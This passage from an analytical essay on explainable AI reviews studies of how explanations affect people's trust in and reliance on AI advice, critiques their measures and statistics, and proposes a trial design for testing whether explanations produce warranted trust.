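Accuracy also counts both kinds of mistake equally. Without explanations, people follow wrong advice 8 times and reject right advice 24 times. With explanations, the figures are 16 and 8. If following wrong advice is more than twice as harmful as rejecting right advice, people are better off without the explanations. That could easily be true in a self-driving car, where a passenger who takes the wheel unnecessarily loses a little comfort, but one who doesn't take it when the car makes a mistake may hit a motorcyclist.

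### What the usual measures miss

A questionnaire records people's attitude to a system, so it can't show by itself whether that attitude is warranted. It may also record a different attitude from the one the researchers meant to measure. In the preregistered study *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, 418 people in the UK each looked at 15 predictions about whether a skin lesion was a melanoma. They saw the image, a melanoma score, a score for how familiar this kind of image was to the system, and a map of the pixels that mattered most. They then rated their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy. The three ratings had correlations of 0.87 to 0.93 with one another, so most people were probably reporting the same general impression in all three.

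The researchers measured calibration as the distance between these ratings and the system's actual performance on the cases each person saw. They also varied the introduction. The only introduction that reliably affected calibration told one group that slightly blurring or rotating an image could change the prediction a lot. The effect appeared only in the ratings of individual cases, and only for some of the six performance measures the researchers used as benchmarks. Examples of confident or unconfident predictions made little difference.

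Calibration did not improve over the 15 cases, but the researchers didn't tell participants the true diagnoses, so they had little to learn from. The set of cases a participant saw accounted for about 31% of the variation in the calibration of their trust ratings. The researchers took this as a sign that participants noticed how good the predictions were. However, the system's performance differed between sets, so the gap between ratings and performance would have varied even if everyone had given the same rating. The sets accounted for only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves. All participants also saw the same kind of explanation, so the study can't show whether it helped.

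Questions about understanding have a similar weakness. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, written explanations of charts raised perceived trust by 0.255 points on a five-point scale, and almost all of this rise was associated with a rise in perceived understanding. The explanations raised perceived understanding by 0.351 points, and each extra point of perceived understanding was associated with 0.682 points more trust. Multiplying the two gives 0.239 points of the rise in trust. The remaining 0.016 points could not be distinguished from zero.

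The researchers say this doesn't show that perceived understanding causes trust, because they did not vary understanding separately. People rated understanding and trust on the same kind of scale, and anyone who liked the text could have rated both higher. Some of the texts also advertised the system. In the one about faulty circuit boards, people read that such charts had raised inspectors' detection of defects from 82% to 93%, which is a reason for trust that has little to do with understanding. If perceived understanding does cause trust, an explanation that only made people feel they understood would raise trust just as much.

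Reliance is behaviour, so it avoids these problems, but a single reliance rate combines cases where people accept right advice with cases where they accept wrong advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) separates over-reliance, which is accepting wrong advice, from under-reliance, which is rejecting right advice. These rates can still mislead, because someone who agrees with the advice might have given the same answer without it. Researchers can address this by asking people for an answer before showing them the advice, then counting how often they switch.

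A study can also ask people to predict what the system will do, which is the only one of these measures that directly tests whether they understand it. But people can perfectly predict a system that always answers "yes" without knowing when "yes" is right. And in the experiment with Dutch house prices, interval counterfactuals increased people's reliance on the model without significantly improving their ability to predict its output.

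### When the system is wrong

An explanation should be most useful when it could expose a mistake the system has made. Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* with 218 people who judged six applicants for a job as an insurance and finance clerk. Participants saw each applicant's CV and a suitability score that supposedly came from an algorithm. Three of the scores were accurate and three were 40% too low. Half of the participants also saw a bar chart of how five features, such as final grade and English skills, had affected the score.

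The charts for the wrong scores contained visible mistakes. One showed an applicant's English lowering their score, although the CV described it as fluent. People who saw the charts stayed closer to the wrong scores than people who didn't (p = 0.003), although Hunsicker and colleagues had expected them to compare the chart with the CV and notice the mistakes. The charts made little difference when the scores were accurate.

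This result was exploratory, and the effect was fairly small. The paper also overstates part of the evidence, giving p < 0.001 for the difference between the charts' effects on accurate and wrong scores when its test statistic corresponds to about 0.007. Still, the result illustrates why the choice of measure matters. The charts raised people's ratings of their own understanding from 2.58 to 3.04 out of 5 but barely changed their ratings of trust, so the explanations would have looked harmless in a study that used only the trust questionnaire.

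Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied answers that people could not easily check. They recruited 125 high-school graduates and gave each eight mathematics, physics or chemistry problems from a very hard Indian entrance exam, with answers from the language model DeepSeek R1. Half the answers were wrong. Participants earned $0.25 for each answer they correctly judged to be right or wrong.

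Palod and colleagues compared five groups of 25 participants. One group saw only the model's answers. Each of the others also saw either the full reasoning the model wrote before answering, a summary of that reasoning, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it. The study defines false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap | False trust |
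|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60% | 54% | 6 points | 47% |
| Argument for | 74% | 58% | 16 points | 44% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 21 points | 41% |
| Summary of reasoning | 66% | 51% | 15 points | 44% |
| Full reasoning | 75% | 54% | 21 points | 42% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that the model's reasoning and the one-sided arguments increased false trust, and that only the two-sided arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't support this. False trust was highest in the group that saw no explanation. Every kind of explanation helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, and the full reasoning helped as much as the two-sided arguments did. They suggest that the group without explanations did badly because its members knew too little to judge an answer on its own. But they had assigned people to the groups at random, so the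 other groups presumably knew no more, and the explanations may be why they did better.

Participants accepted wrong answers least often with two-sided arguments and most often with one-sided arguments. Palod and colleagues expected this pattern, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the differences could easily be due to chance.

The helpfulness ratings are more worrying. People found the one-sided arguments helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer 83% of the time, compared with 57% for the full reasoning, even though a different model had written the arguments afterwards. When people found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. Some of them may have rightly rejected an answer because they saw that the reasoning was poor, so reasoning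 they rated unhelpful may still have helped them judge the answer.

### Raising doubts only when trust is high

Explanations might work better if they responded to how much the person already trusts the system. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tested this with lay people answering science questions and doctors diagnosing patients. Each group had 30 lay people or 20 doctors, and each person worked through 30 problems. For each problem, they gave an initial answer, saw the assistant's advice and stated confidence, and then gave a final answer, earning $0.10 if it was correct. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the assistant from 0 to 10.

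Trust affected how people treated the next piece of advice. When doctors' trust was high, they accepted 26% of the assistant's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its right diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

Srinivasan and Thomason then added counter-explanations, which gave one or two reasons why the advice might be wrong. One group saw them only when trust was above 8. When trust was that high, over-reliance was 10 to 23% lower than in a group that never saw them, and accuracy was 8 to 20% higher. Across all problems where people had first disagreed with the assistant, the benefits were smaller but still appeared in almost every comparison. Supporting explanations, shown only when trust was below 5, similarly reduced under-reliance.

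Showing counter-explanations every time helped less. With an overconfident assistant, it made people's decisions worse when their trust was high. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that people stop reading counter-explanations closely if they see them on every problem.

The content of the explanations may not have been the main reason for the improvement. In another experiment, the researchers made people wait ten seconds before answering when their trust was high, and this also reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy. The explanations in these experiments also can't have been faithful, because the assistant was simulated. A computer drew its answers at random with a set chance of being right, and the language model GPT-4o wrote the explanations separately. They could contain information about biology or medicine, but not about why the assistant had given its advice. The approach also worked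 in an experiment with a real language model as the assistant, but a language model's explanation doesn't always reflect what produced its answer.

This makes the study good evidence that explanations can improve reliance, but not that they do so by revealing how a system works. Another practical obstacle is that the method depends on people reporting their trust after every problem. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from behaviour instead, but their estimates were not accurate enough to identify when trust was very high or low.

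### Do explanations improve decisions on average?

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 33 studies from 27 articles. Each study assigned different people to different kinds of support and measured how often they chose correctly in a classification task.

Advice with explanations improved performance by 0.52 standard deviations compared with no help, so a typical person who had both did better than about 70% of people who had neither. But most of the benefit seems to come from the advice. In a comparison covering 7,706 participants, adding explanations to the advice improved performance by only 0.09 standard deviations (95% interval 0.01 to 0.16). A typical person who saw the explanations did better than about 54% of those who saw only the advice.

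Even this small gain may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, meaning the risk that flaws in its design or reporting had distorted the results:

| Risk of bias | Gain from adding explanations to advice |
|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 |
| High | 0.28 |

The gain in the low-risk studies was not statistically significant. Only four of the 33 studies were in the high-risk group, but without them the overall gain fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant (p = 0.06).

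The estimate for counterfactuals was −0.02, with an interval from −0.26 to 0.21, so they could help or hurt a little, but there is no good evidence of either. The estimate for feature-importance explanations was slightly higher, at 0.11, but the differences between types were not significant. Haag also counted "anchors" as counterfactuals, although these describe changes that would not alter the prediction and so are closer to semifactuals.

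An average gain in accuracy also doesn't show that people became better at recognising mistakes. In the invented task, accuracy rose by 8 points even though people became worse at recognising them. The same could happen in any study where the system is more accurate than the people using it. We can't tell from Haag's data how often this happened, because the analysis combined only overall scores. The studies also varied a good deal, so some designs may have had larger effects than the small average.

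### Is calibration through explanation impossible?

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* argues that better design won't solve these problems, because a faithful explanation of a complex model has to be as intricate as the model itself, and most users can't follow it. It argues that simplifying the explanation makes it easier to follow but less faithful, and leaves users with a false sense of understanding. It adds that explanations which use a simpler model to imitate the original tend to be least accurate in borderline cases, where people most need them.

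They propose verification instead, in which experts would test a system's outputs against known results and certify it, and users would trust the certificate. Medicine already works this way in some cases. Doctors have prescribed acetaminophen for decades because trials showed that it works, although nobody fully understands how.

The argument is persuasive about complete explanations, but a partial explanation can be both faithful and simple. "You would have got the loan with an income of $40,000" is true of Alice's lender and easy to understand, even though it leaves out most of the rule. It may still mislead her about the rest, as it did when she changed jobs. That risk is a reason to choose the partial explanation carefully, but it doesn't make the explanation unfaithful.

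There is also evidence that explanations can calibrate trust. Srinivasan and Thomason's counter-explanations reduced over-reliance, and Palod and colleagues' participants distinguished right answers from wrong ones at least slightly better with every kind of explanation, though that study was small. But these results also partly support the case for verification, because counter-explanations seem to work by making people check the answer, and a pause with no explanation had a similar effect.

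*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* cites a study of 457 clinicians in which a biased AI system with explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. The explanations did not help the clinicians notice the bias, which shows that explanations can fail as a safeguard. But the drop in accuracy combines the effects of the biased advice and the explanations, so it doesn't show that the explanations did harm.

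Verification also has a limit, because knowing how often a system is right doesn't show users which of its answers are wrong. Suppose a certificate showed that the system in the invented task is right in 80 of 100 cases. The sensible response would be to follow the system every time, which would give users 80 correct answers, more than they got with or without explanations. To do better than 80, they would need information about the individual case, which could come from an explanation, a reliable confidence score or their own knowledge.

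### What an adequate trial would need

None of these studies has everything needed to show that an explanation produces warranted trust. Srinivasan and Thomason come closest. Their study included a group that saw no explanations, both right and wrong advice, payment for correct answers, and 30 rounds with feedback, but none of its explanations was known to be faithful.

A better trial could use a lending rule that the researchers know exactly and past loans with known outcomes. For each prediction, they could calculate a true counterfactual and write a false one of the same length, for example about a feature that the rule ignores. One group would see only the predictions, a second would also see the true counterfactuals, and a third would see the false ones instead. If the second and third groups trusted the rule equally, any difference from the first group would be due to the wording of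 the explanations rather than their truth.

In each group, some people would use a rule that is right 80% of the time, and others would use a rule that is right 60% of the time. This would test Jacovi and colleagues' requirement that warranted trust depend on how trustworthy the system is. An explanation that raised trust in both rules equally would fail that test.

Participants would decide on each loan before and after seeing the prediction, and would lose more money for approving a loan that defaulted than for refusing a good one. They would return over several weeks and learn what happened to each loan. Near the end, the researchers could make the better rule worse without telling participants. People whose trust was warranted should then follow it less, and those with true counterfactuals might notice sooner. All participants could also predict the rule's decisions on new applicants,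 to show whether any change in trust came with understanding.

Such a trial would need to be fairly large, because people can only over-rely on a system when it is wrong. To have a good chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the acceptance of wrong advice, each group would need to judge about 390 wrong predictions. With 30 loans per person, that takes about 65 people per group for the rule that is right 80% of the time, and about 33 for the one that is right 60% of the time. In practice, each group would need more people, because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other. Researchers could save money by making the better rule wrong more often, but people who see many mistakes may become more careful than they would be with a system that rarely fails.
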